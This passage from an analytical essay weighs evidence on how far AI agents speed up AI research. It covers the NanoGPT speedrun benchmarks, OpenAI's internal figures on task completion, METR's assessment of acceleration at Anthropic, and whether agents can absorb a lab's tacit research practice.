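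Each of the benchmark's 19 tasks starts from one record-holding program and asks the agent to reproduce the next record. The agent works either without help or with hints, which range from pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-English) to a description like a short research paper. The score is the share of the human improvement that the agent recovers:

(old record − agent's time) / (old record − next record)

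If the record fell from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent's program takes 9, the agent scores 50%. Across 6,840 runs, the best agents recovered less than half of the improvement, and they struggled even with detailed hints.

As followers, these agents had almost every advantage: the same hardware as the people they were copying, a working program to start from, and in some runs an outline of the answer. Neither secrecy nor a shortage of chips can explain their failures. They lacked the skill to turn a correct description into fast, working code, and written ideas are of limited use without it. The result is from 2025, though, and models have improved greatly since.

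In later tests, agents had to find improvements themselves. Intology's *NanoGPT-Bench* ran three agent systems, Codex, Claude Code and Autoresearch, on problems from the same contest, and they recovered 9.3% of the progress people had made. The agents used most of their compute to adjust settings. Claude Code and Autoresearch considered changing the algorithm more often than Codex, but they usually did not try it.

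A test in July 2026 compared agents and people by cost. Interviews with two prolific contestants suggested that people spend about $2,500 worth of labour on each further 1% gain in speed. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, starting from a record set in March, found only gains that disappeared on retesting, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real ones. The best agent runs were better value than human labour up to a budget of about $3,000, beyond which people were better value. Agents could therefore find some cheap improvements quickly but ran out of ideas sooner than people did. The test predates OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the best current agents would probably do better.

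The contest's history shows how using known techniques can lead to inventing new ones. One analysis sorted the records by the origin of their main idea. Techniques that contestants took from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, techniques they adapted substantially added a factor of 3.0, and new inventions added a factor of 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records used a new invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Most of the gain came from existing knowledge, but the contestants had to invent more as they used it up. AI agents share credit with people for four records, all of which used borrowed or adapted ideas. Most recent human records did too, so four cases are too few to show that agents are less original.

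Results on a small model may also be poor predictors of results on a large one if the savings from new algorithms grow with scale, as Gundlach argues in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*. Agents working on a model that trains in 86 seconds could then miss the most valuable ideas or discard them as useless.

### What agents do inside OpenAI

Tests with fixed tasks and public answers leave out most of what happens in a lab. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often agents finish, without human help, the tasks that the company's researchers give them.

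| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large gains for seven months, but part of them may come from researchers learning what to delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed over the period. The figures also don't show how much OpenAI's research as a whole has sped up. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that researchers find the agents very useful.

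EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that coding agents had an estimated success rate of 79% at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

If team practice were the main obstacle, agents should do worst where people have written down the least. These two figures don't fit that prediction well. Agents did best at spotting trouble in a training run, a standard example of a skill people learn by experience. They did less well at serving code, even though a lab has large amounts of it for them to read. But "monitoring" may mostly mean noticing that a run has crashed and restarting it, which requires much less judgement than working out why a model has stopped learning. Serving code also has to fit a large private system with many constraints that engineers may know about but have never documented.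 Without examples of the tasks, outsiders can't tell whether the figures are evidence against team practice being the main obstacle.

A different explanation is that agents do well wherever a computer can check the result, because RL can then train them for the work. Mathematics and programming are the clearest cases. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update to its capability tests, added more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models have plenty of published tests to learn from, so a lack of text can't be the whole problem. But the qualities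 that make a test useful to METR are harder to find in writing, and they are also hard for a computer to check.

The two explanations overlap, because people can usually write an automatic check only for something they can state precisely. They also lead to similar expectations about which work agents will find hardest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company's researchers complained most about agents' research judgement, and that high-level planning was still a tiny share of what agents wrote there in August. It also reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

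AI's weakness at coming up with research ideas may not last. The researchers OpenAI interviewed said that people came up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same data to argue that forecasters expect too much. Extrapolating from benchmarks suggests that by September the best models should have been able to complete tasks of 26.7 hours with 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times what OpenAI's data show for real research work, which implies a task length of

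26.7 × 60 / 133 ≈ 12 minutes

The gap is a good reason not to read benchmark results as forecasts of automated research. But 80% is a hard standard for real tasks, because some are badly specified or impossible. The growth since March is also evidence of progress, unless better delegation explains nearly all of it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the best outside estimate of how much AI speeds up a frontier lab. METR staff spent more than 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 people, and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and AI use.

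Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and compared growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025. Scores were rising 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about

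1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This counts against the simplest form of the compute view, in which progress can't speed up unless the supply of chips grows faster. Chips may still matter, because a lab can also use extra compute to run experiments and the agents.

The estimate is fragile. Other reasonable analysis choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the result to 1.4. There was no control group, and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. The scores also come from well-specified tasks, where agents are strongest. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

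Readers also can't check the most important evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, including details of bottlenecks, estimates of algorithmic progress and several intermediate measures. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads METR's report as showing no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but he acknowledges that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Ajeya Cotra of METR concludes from the assessment that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says only that Anthropic's July models may plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold.

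Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If some figures and a list of bottlenecks could speed up a rival, part of what a frontier lab knows fits easily into a document. But companies tend to withhold too much when they aren't sure, so the redactions are evidence of what Anthropic believed, not of what a rival could have done with the information.

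Acceleration also changes how much progress a lag represents. A follower four months behind a lab moving at its old speed has four months of progress to make up. If the lab now moves 1.9 times as fast, the same lag represents about seven and a half months of progress at the old rate. The gap in ability could therefore grow even if the lag in calendar time stays the same, unless the follower's own agents speed it up as much.

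### Whether AI can learn a lab's practice

Sceptics about an intelligence explosion can accept nearly all of this and still expect institutions to slow it down. As agents take over the easy work, the remaining work takes up more of everyone's time, as OpenAI says of its own research. If that work depends on habits and judgement a team has built up over years, a new model won't have them when its training ends.

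But an AI system inside a lab can see much more than an outsider with a paper, including the code, the records of failed runs, and often the discussions in which people decided what to try. Anthropic has already used Claude to describe how the company does research. For *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories and subcategories. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude then investigated how each kind of task gets done and how much of it AI does. By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it fully autonomously. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person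 supervised.

Claude also produced the ratings, so the 26% deserves some caution. Still, the survey shows that a lab can map its own work in detail largely by machine. No laboratory in Collins's study of the TEA laser had such a map. Mapping tasks is far from being able to do them, though, and the map may miss whatever people settle in conversation.

OpenAI offers an example of agents passing on practical knowledge. Several of its teams held office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that weren't working. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal support channel also fell, apparently without moving to another channel. OpenAI says agents are good at solving problems with its research systems. The British physicists could get this kind of help only by telephoning or visiting somebody with a working laser. Within a lab, many copies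 of an agent can now give it at once.

Agents can also notice details that people never thought to record. In the NanoGPT contest, an agent found that a setting had been having no effect in the compiled program, a mistake that human contestants had missed for months. The length of the laser's electrical lead was the same kind of detail, but the NanoGPT mistake was in code that an agent could search.

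The reply is therefore convincing for engineering and troubleshooting. It is weaker for choosing a research direction, because records show what a team tried but seldom why an experienced researcher rejected an idea after a minute's thought. Even a complete record of past choices may not help much with a new kind of model. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue, and if that takes a fixed amount of time in each research cycle, it limits how much faster the cycle can get.

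Outsiders have little evidence about automated AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the available information as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. A lab could test the disagreement directly by giving two copies of the same model the same research tasks and chips, but letting only one read the lab's internal records. If that copy did much better, the lab's practice would be valuable and possible to write down. If both did equally badly on tasks where experienced staff succeed, the staff would have know-how that the records don't contain.
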